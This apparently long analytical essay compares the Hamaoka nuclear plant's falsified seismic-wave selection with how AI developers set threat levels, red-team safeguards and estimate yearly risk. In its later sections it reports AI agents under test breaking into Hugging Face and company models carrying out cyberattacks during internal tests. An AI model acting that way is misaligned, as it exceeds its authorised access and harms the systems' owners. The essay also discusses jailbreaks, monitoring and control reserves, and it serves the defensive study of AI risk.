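In California, Salditch and colleagues (2020) assembled 162 years of reports on how strongly earthquakes shook people and buildings. The official maps predicted stronger shaking than the reports showed. Part of the gap may come from converting the maps' accelerations into the intensities that people described. Even so, the error was in the opposite direction from Tohoku's, and critics who look only at disasters will tend to miss such overestimates.

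Tests of AI safeguards would have the same clustering problem. A published jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so one year without a known failure at 20 companies is much weaker evidence than 20 independent years without one.

### How Chubu Electric chose its waves

If nobody can check a design level against experience, people have to judge it by the method used to choose it. At the Hamaoka nuclear plant, those who chose the design level gave the regulator a false account of their method.

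Hamaoka stands about 200 km west of Tokyo, in an area where the government expects a very large earthquake on the Nankai Trough, an undersea plate boundary. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request. The company later built a 22-metre sea wall, and in 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart two reactors.

Part of the application relied on simulated earthquakes. Engineers cannot know exactly how a fault will break, so they simulate the same earthquake repeatedly with different random numbers. Each run produces a wave, a record of how the ground would move at the plant. According to Chubu Electric's March 2026 report, the company told the NRA at a meeting in January 2019 that for each case it would make 20 waves, average their strength across the range of frequencies, and use the wave closest to the average.

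It had 225 such cases. According to slides from Chubu Electric, they covered earthquakes on nearby faults, earthquakes inside the sinking plate, and a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on the plate boundary. Staff had used two other ways of choosing the wave:

| | What staff did | Period | Cases identified by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | Made many sets of 20, such as 100 sets, and chose one set. Its closest-to-average wave went to the regulator | From 2012 at the latest | At least 105 |
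| Method 2 | Chose a wave from the whole pool, then chose 19 others so that it was the closest to their average | From 2018 | 3 from documents, about 80 according to staff |

Method 2 began after the NRA asked for stricter assumptions in May 2018. The NRA told the company to consider an earthquake on A-17, a fault beside the plant, and to assume that faults near the site could break at depths shallower than 8 km. The company moved the limit to 5 km and had to rerun its simulations. When none of the sets in Method 1 gave a suitable wave, staff entered every wave into a spreadsheet (2,000 in the report's example). They kept those that fell within the plant's main design motion, picked one, and assembled a set around it.

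For combined earthquakes on several faults, staff expected the results to show strong shaking and went straight to Method 2. They looked for waves no more than, say, 1.1 times the main design motion. Before settling on one, they checked it with the people responsible for making the plant's equipment and buildings earthquake-resistant. The plant's existing design therefore helped determine the shaking estimate, the kind of mixing Cornell had warned against.

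An example with invented numbers shows why Method 2 is worse than Method 1. Suppose the logarithm of a wave's strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. An honest choice from one set of 20 waves gives roughly the median strength. Under Method 1, choosing the weakest of 100 sets lowers the result by about 20 percent, because averages of 20 waves don't vary much. Under Method 2, about 45 waves in a pool of 2,000 lie more than two standard deviations below the median. An engineer can pick a wave two standard deviations down, which has only 45 percent of the median strength, and fill the rest of the set with equally weak ones.

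A reviewer who received those 20 waves could recalculate the average and confirm that the chosen wave was closest to it. The false claim was about how the set had been assembled, which the reviewer could not see.

### What the fraud did to the 1,200 gal figure

In September 2023 the NRA approved a design motion of 1,200 gal for the plant, according to AFP's *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* (2026). A gal is an acceleration of 1 cm/s², so this is about 1.2 g.

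Kamisawa (2026) points out in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that the company set the 1,200 gal figure without the manipulated waves, using a separate method that estimates shaking from an earthquake's size and distance. But the simulations could have shown that the figure was too low. In the version the company submitted, the strongest motion from the A-17 fault alone was 1,115 gal, just under that figure. Kamisawa, who writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, guesses that staff manipulated the data to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal. The selection steps in the company's own report support that guess.

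Nobody has established how strong the shaking would have been under the stated rule, and in March 2026 the company had not yet worked it out. An honest calculation might have left the figure at 1,200 gal or raised it substantially.

Kamisawa also criticises the stated rule as only a rough assessment of what a plant must withstand. The criticism is fair, because about half of the simulated waves will be stronger than one near the average. The company ran extra cases with harsher assumptions, but it applied the same selection to those.

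### How the fraud came out

From August 2018, members of the company's nuclear civil engineering department said repeatedly that the documents for the regulator did not describe what staff were really doing, but the company did not change the documents. Senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and again in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

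In February 2025 a whistleblower went to the NRA, which began questioning the company in May. After the first meeting, staff told the president that they could explain everything on technical grounds. In October the NRA asked for the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. Those reports mentioned swapping waves, and within a month the department admitted to the company's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation. The company told the NRA in December and the public on 5 January 2026.

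The NRA stopped its review of the plant, formally ordered the company on 14 January to report the facts by the end of March, and began its own inspection. Commissioner Koshun Yamaoka, quoted by NEI Magazine, said that in research the company's conduct would be "equivalent to fabrication or falsification". The inspectors found that staff had sometimes chosen from nearly 30,000 data points. They also found that the company had rewritten data affecting 69 of the 225 cases after the questioning began, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said, "We suspect there was a cover-up."

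In September, a committee of outside lawyers confirmed misconduct, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases (Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026)). It had too little material to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's 张. The committee did not link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team over delays (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026)). On 14 September the company said it would withdraw both applications, and Hayashi and Katsuno announced they would resign at the end of the month. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself.

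The company expected to book a special loss of 380 billion yen after the scandal, according to the headline of *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). On 26 November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. According to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), it asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay. On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. They expected a penalty before the end of the year.

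The NRA's responsibility is harder to judge. Kamisawa argues that it should have checked the supporting data, and CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026) demands a review of its past screening. The NRA did expose the fraud, but only after a tip, and more than a year after it had approved the design motion. It could have asked for the contractor's reports in 2019, and when it finally did ask, the company's explanation failed within weeks.

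### Protection in reserve for attacks beyond the threat level

Hazard estimates can be wrong for decades without anyone noticing, so an AI developer should keep some protection in reserve for attackers who exceed the threat level it designed for and get past the safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attacker a year gets past a developer's safeguards and then needs a month of access to do serious harm. If the developer detects the attacker and cuts off access within a week in four cases out of five, serious harm falls to an average of once every five years. If the rate of attempts is inversely proportional to the square of the effort involved, the safeguards would have to withstand 2.2 times as much effort to achieve the same reduction. The reserve ability to detect attackers and cut off their access may well be cheaper, and like FLEX it doesn't require the developer to forecast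 the attacker's method.

The reserve could include people who review a random sample of conversations, a tested way to switch off a dangerous ability within hours, a weaker model that customers can be moved to, and an agreed contact in government. As with Level 2 tsunamis, others may have to do part of the work, because a developer cannot, for example, quarantine a city.

The NRC's 2019 vote suggests that any such reserve must still work after an attack has defeated the main safeguards. If a developer's monitoring uses the same filter that the attacker has fooled, it will probably miss the same conversations, and the four-in-five figure can't be relied on. The developer should therefore test the reserve as if every other safeguard had already failed.

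A reserve cannot help with some harms. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, or a developer has published them, nobody can take them back, so the threat level for theft should be higher. A developer might also use the reserve to excuse a lower threat level elsewhere, much as some people in Taro treated the walls as a reason to stay. The developer should get credit for the reserve only to the extent that drills have shown it works.

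### Letting outsiders repeat the choice

Chubu Electric's documents followed the stated rule if a reviewer looked only at the 20 waves in each set. An AI developer could mislead a reviewer in the same way, even unintentionally. Suppose a red team breaks its safeguards in 80 percent of week-long campaigns. If the developer runs ten campaigns, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one fails to break them. A safety case that accurately describes only that campaign would make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

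Outsiders therefore need to be able to repeat the choice of threat level from the beginning. Before any testing starts, the developer could give an independent reviewer the rule for choosing the level, the data that will go into it, and a list of every planned campaign. Red teams and contractors would send their results directly to the reviewer as well as to the developer. The reviewer would then recalculate the level and rerun a few campaigns it chooses itself. If the regulator at Hamaoka had picked the random numbers itself and received all the waves, staff would have had little room to use either method.

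Chubu Electric's staff chose some of the seismic waves after consulting the designers about what the plant could withstand. An AI developer should settle its estimate of attackers before it learns how much effort its safeguards withstand, or it may fit the estimate to the safeguards. A delayed release creates pressure to do this, much as a delayed restart does.

Red-team results and records of real attacks would help attackers if they became public, as developers will point out. The reviewer can therefore work under confidentiality, as nuclear regulators do with the details of a design-basis threat. The public could still see the rule, the resulting level and the reviewer's verdict.

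A choice that others can reproduce may still be wrong. Twenty honestly calculated seismic waves can rest on a wrong model of the fault, just as an honest count of novices can leave out the attackers who matter most. Reviewers will also miss some problems. Staff at Chubu Electric complained internally for years without effect, and then one message to the regulator set off the investigation that ended the application. Employees and contractors of an AI developer need a similar route to an outside body, with protection from dismissal for using it.

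## 2023 to 2026: which attackers AI developers design against

AI developers have published a form of threat level since September 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set capability thresholds and matched them with groups of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had proposed such policies earlier that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. Eleven of the policies include measures against theft of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

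According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Whether protections were adequate depended partly on which attackers they had to stop.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a scale for attackers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker:

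| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Capable state agency on a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

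They also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. A developer at level 3 can probably stop a crime syndicate, but not a state agency.

This scale works like the intensity scale that Cornell used for earthquakes. It describes how severe an attack is, but not how often attacks will happen or which ones a developer must withstand. The steps are also far apart, so a developer at level 3 has made no clear claim about withstanding a group of 30 people with $3 million.

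RAND has since adapted the scale to the methods behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes its framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive". It sets out the protection a developer would probably need against a given attacker, and leaves someone else to choose the attacker. Cornell wanted seismologists and engineers to divide their work in the same way.

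### Whom ASL-3 covers

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, with the release of its model Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop and those it need not:

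| | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Private groups** | Activists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new kinds of attack |
| **States** | Broad campaigns with known techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| **Employees** | Those without access to systems that process the weights | Those who have or can request such access, and anyone a state has compromised |

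By RAND's scale, ASL-3 covers most of class 3 but leaves out the most dangerous insiders.

Anthropic excluded the state programmes and the ten groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is about the consequences of an attack, and Anthropic did not claim that such attacks are rare. The argument makes sense for a state that already has weapons experts and would keep the stolen weights to itself. It is weaker if the state passes the weights on or somebody leaks them, because novices could then use the model without any safeguards. The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter and said that even states should not be able to steal the weights without significant expense.

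Anthropic's broad exclusion of insiders took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this happen. It added that the few employees who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

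A small number of people can still pose a sizeable risk. If 50 employees have access and each has a 0.2 percent chance a year of stealing the weights (both invented figures), the chance of a theft is about 10 percent a year. Anthropic may have had good evidence that the real chance was much lower, but it published no estimate.

For misuse through its own products, Anthropic named no attackers. It required red-teaming to show that people with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote leaves open the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark, because these depend on factors such as how quickly the company can detect and respond to a jailbreak. That is a fair reason not to fix one number for every model, but a reader cannot tell from the policy whether the safeguards should withstand ten hours of skilled effort or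 a thousand.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from what a model can do. The table summarises thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still compared these versions in July 2026.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
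|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, "High"** | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically |
| **OpenAI, "Critical"** | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without a human | Breaks into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or attacks in new ways given only a broad goal |
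| **Google DeepMind** | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on ability and Google DeepMind's depends on harm. Google DeepMind has recommended RAND security levels to protect against theft since February 2025. For example, it suggests level 2 for models that help with these weapons.

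Other companies also describe the people a model might help. In passages that METR quotes, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes an individual with only introductory knowledge of biology, and Meta describes "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill.

These descriptions cover the people whom the model would help to build a weapon. They do not set a threat level, which defines the attackers that the safeguards must stop. A novice in biology may be an expert at jailbreaking, or may copy a jailbreak from an expert, so a developer cannot assume that a threshold about novices calls only for safeguards against weak attacks.

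### Scenarios without frequencies

The policies share the weakness that Cornell found in the "maximum credible" earthquake. Anthropic says that ASL-3 must stop organised cybercriminals but need not stop states, and it does not estimate how often either will attack. The only number in its list, about ten, refers to groups rather than attacks. Someone deciding whether to pay for RAND level 4 instead of level 3 therefore cannot tell from the policy how much the risk would fall.

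Google DeepMind comes closest to a hazard estimate because it uses expected harm, which combines how often an event happens with how bad it is, but its thresholds give no figure for "severe scale".

The NRC's design-basis threat has no return period either, but the NRC, as regulator, sets the threat and oversees the tests, whereas AI developers mostly choose the attackers, tests and pass mark themselves.

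The policies also lack numbers for how much risk companies will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, which are like hypotheses missing from a seismic logic tree.

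The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they depend on the scorers' judgement. Still, a policy that copied each company's best practices would score 54 percent, so much of the shortfall seems avoidable. Risk analysis is the exception. The same policy would score only 39 percent on it, so companies may lack methods there as well as willingness.

### What the law asks for

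The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a design-basis threat. Companies that sign it must set a security goal naming the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code does not specify how much access insiders have, so a company could perhaps satisfy it with a definition of insiders as narrow as ASL-3's.

Signatories must also define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must include a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment, later gains in the model's ability and safeguard failures. The code leaves the size of the margin to the company.

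Anthropic's experience shows why a fixed margin is difficult to set. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements, between a tested model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the figure with informal forecasts because it thought evaluation science was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic 2026, version history).

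California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the harm instead of the attacker, much as a building code might define collapse without specifying the shaking a building must survive. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, both treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts the property damage from a single incident. Neither definition sets a yearly probability, unlike the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues.

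SB 53 leaves the rest to the developer, which must publish a framework, describe its thresholds and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This makes published commitments matter more, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

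On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives three thresholds from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

| The model can | Attackers the industry should stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
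| Help a well-funded team to develop new ones | Well-resourced groups, which probably calls for RAND level 4 | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Teams backed by leading states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, and improve red-teaming |

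The recommendations cover more capable attackers than ASL-3, which excluded many insiders and most state attacks aimed at the company. But they are not binding on anyone, including Anthropic, which writes, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The company says it made the change because fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and because the risk to society depends on every developer. If careful companies pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also link the value of their precautions to what other companies do. OpenAI uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what already exists.

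In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The policy had always allowed for revisions, but a promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it when a pause becomes likely. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies measuring risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

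The argument from competition has some force when another company offers an equally capable model, because attackers turned away by one company may use the other's model, and the first company's safeguards then prevent little harm. The argument fails for the most capable model, which has no equal substitute. Anthropic partly allows for this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether it meets these conditions.

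Builders face the same kind of competition, since one who pays for stronger joints can lose work to one who does not. Building codes address this by binding every builder. Anthropic likewise concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Until that happens, the two-column format at least lets readers see how far the company's own plan falls short of the stricter standard.

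### The missing cyber category

Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had listed as a danger that needed investigation. Neither version set a threshold or safeguards for them. The omission does not show that Anthropic had stopped managing the risk, because the company handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents.

In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the model could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. The company acted cautiously on a risk its main policy no longer covered. Version 3.1 of the policy, published the same month, clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Such discretion can produce good decisions, but outsiders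 cannot predict them from the policy or hold the company to them.

### One model for two groups of customers

By November, Anthropic was varying its safeguards by customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Version 2.2 had already allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent assurance.

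Each group of customers needs its own threat level because the attackers differ. In an invented example, a public version has 10 million users, and one in 100,000 attempts serious misuse each year. If safeguards stop 99.9 percent of these 100 attempts, one succeeds every ten years on average. A restricted version has 10,000 vetted users, of whom one in a million attempts serious misuse each year, and nothing stops those attempts. One succeeds every 100 years on average, so the restricted version looks ten times safer.

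But outsiders may also break into a vetted customer's account. If that happens once every five years, and the thief always succeeds, the restricted version becomes about twice as dangerous as the public one. The developer therefore has to include thieves and the customer's own staff in the restricted version's threat level, and check how well the customer protects its accounts.

### After the intrusion of July 2026

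In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR (2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. Traditional threat statements assume that attackers are people, and so does ASL-3's list. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect that month, includes plans to watch for dangerous behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

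In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for smaller hazards, such as AI models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent incidents with its own models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. It apparently left its policy unchanged, since in mid-November the newest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report.

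To measure the strength of its safeguards, Anthropic also set a goal of building an internal red team that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early. The company compared an automated system with bounties for attacks on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Outperforming hundreds of bounty hunters is useful evidence, but it does not show how well the filters would withstand a state with a full-time team, the kind of attacker the company ultimately wants to stay ahead of.

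### A threshold met on a forecast

The question of state attackers became more pressing in November. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. The company can meet it by seeing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself.

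Unlike TEPCO, Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for certainty, which is better practice when evidence arrives late. It had reason to, because the August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

The older policy would have imposed stricter consequences. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for an AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, and it required at least security against theft by states. If Anthropic could not provide that protection, it was supposed to restrict deployment and further scaling. Under version 3.4, RAND level 4 is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic itself commits mainly to research, monitoring and reporting. That gap makes an agreement with the government,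 like those nuclear operators have, more urgent.

On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the release of its next model to strengthen safeguards, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

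Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also called for laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Anthropic had already planned a policy framework on pace, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Critics wanted more than voluntary restraint. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories. Their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the effort and the statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public. A company that answers to shareholders and sets its own threat level will struggle to convince outsiders that it chose the level on safety grounds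 alone.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic revises its policy more often than American building codes change. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, or a revision about every four months, and five of the nine appeared in less than five months of 2026. The International Building Code has a new edition every three years, and the basis for its earthquake maps changes less often. Engineers adopted the 475-year motion in 1978, the 2,475-year map in 1997 and the target for collapse risk in 2009.

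| Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold buffer, allowed six months instead of three between full assessments, added a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 | Looser |
| February 2026 | Turned many requirements into plans or recommendations, dropped the cyber category, required public risk reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting |
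| April 2026 | Let a trust that helps to oversee the company request outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI research, required the company to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Building codes have also become stricter in some ways and looser in others, as the cap near California's faults shows, but the main revisions after the Armenia and Northridge earthquakes tightened requirements for new buildings. Anthropic's revisions have tended to add thresholds and reporting while loosening what the company must do when it reaches a threshold.

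Frequent revision is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, and Anthropic deserves credit for its public change log. Stelling and colleagues point out that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from backsliding. The risk is that a company will adjust a threshold when it is close to reaching it. Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research in both April and July 2026, when its own figures were approaching a factor of two. It said the concept was hard to put into practice, and the July change excluded cases in which AI merely kept overall progress from slowing. It then declared the threshold met anyway, which is some evidence that it was not trying to avoid doing so.

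A developer that makes such a change could report its results under both the old and the new wording in its next two risk reports. Readers would then see whether the change affected the results, and the developer would have to explain any case where it did.

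## 2025 and 2026: estimating risk with AI safeguards in place

Developers' policies name attackers but give no attack frequencies, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to supply the missing numbers. They combine estimates of attack frequency and safeguard strength, much as earthquake engineers combine hazard and fragility curves, but with far less data. The wider field also lacks a stable scientific consensus, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes to the speed of technical change.

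### From red-team hours to a yearly risk

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked through a complete calculation for a hypothetical developer. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that such a calculation is useful because a developer may know how long its safeguards held against a red team but not whether that was long enough.

The developer starts by measuring effort:

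1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm.
2. Each red-team member tries to get answers to as many of the requests as possible. The developer grades each answer from 0, for useless, to 1, for as helpful as the same model without safeguards. It then plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. It doesn't ban red-team accounts, for example, because that would keep interrupting the test. Instead it tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time that a second team needed to get around a ban.
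4. It fits a smooth curve to the results and extends the curve beyond the hours tested.

The last step is an extrapolation, like approving a steel joint for beams larger than any tested in the laboratory. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that the red team keep working after release, for months if necessary. They would pay testers a bonus for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and hire no one who owns shares in the company.

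Experts then estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the average harm from a successful one, D. They also estimate f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers would spend, and p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after that time. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a × f(t) corresponds to the hazard curve and p(t) to the fragility curve. However, p(t) depends on more than the safeguards, since someone who gets every answer from the model may still fail to cause harm.

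Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker benefits from Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards, they take E(r) days longer, where E(r) comes from the red team's curves:

p(r/Q + E(r), with safeguards) = p(r/Q, without safeguards)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker who gets two answers a day from an AI model has a 10 percent chance of success after 60 answers, which takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for all 60 answers adds 90 days, the attacker reaches the same 10 percent chance after 120 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5 percent would persist for 120, the safeguards cut the share of attackers who reach that 10 percent chance from 50 percent to 5 percent.

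The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the release and compares the difference with a threshold, T. This makes sense for judging one release, but it limits only the risk that release adds. If ten developers each add slightly less than T, the total increase could be almost ten times T, unless the same attackers would have used any of the ten models.

The equations also assume that attempts are independent, that their number stays fixed, and that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious inputs. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would raise false alarms.

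### One month to respond

Attackers may find a way past the safeguards after release. The hypothetical developer therefore promises to bring the risk down within a month of any evaluation that predicts the risk will exceed T. If better safeguards aren't ready, the developer restricts access to the model.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and after the failure they progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model. With the example inputs, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed T, because a novice needs time to finish an attempt. A developer that responds within one month therefore does so at least two months before the risk would exceed T.

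The month is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say. It would be far too long if someone could cause large-scale harm within days of getting past the safeguards, a case they leave open. The simulation also assumes that news of the failure attracts no extra attempts. Attackers who respond to defences would probably make more attempts after such news, so the three months may be optimistic.

More fundamentally, the calculation covers only novices with less than $30,000, on one route to harm. The safety case's claim that the model cannot raise the risk above T in any other way rests on experts' judgement of capability tests. If the experts are wrong about a well-funded group, the red team's results will not reveal the mistake, because the red team was imitating novices.

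### Attempts, success and harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) covers more kinds of attacker with a simpler formula. For each type of attack, expected harm is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that one succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The extra harm from AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. A further multiplier reflects how widely the developer releases the model.

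For cyberattacks, the calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper's four authors divided this total among ten types of attack and chose values of N, P and h consistent with it. They then chose values for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The extra harm would be about $68 billion a year if anyone could use such a model through a public interface.

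The authors describe these inputs as their own illustrative priors. Matching the $500 billion total is a weak check, because doubling the attempts and halving their success rate gives the same total. About 73 percent of the extra harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation does not account for better defence. Even if better defence prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion of the extra harm would remain.

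The paper compares these totals with the $1 billion mark in California's SB 53 and finds that damage under public access exceeds it even at the low end of the cybercrime estimate. The comparison is rough because the mark applies to damage from a single incident, while the totals cover a year of mostly small ones. To keep damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. No published measurement shows whether identity checks and monitoring achieve that.

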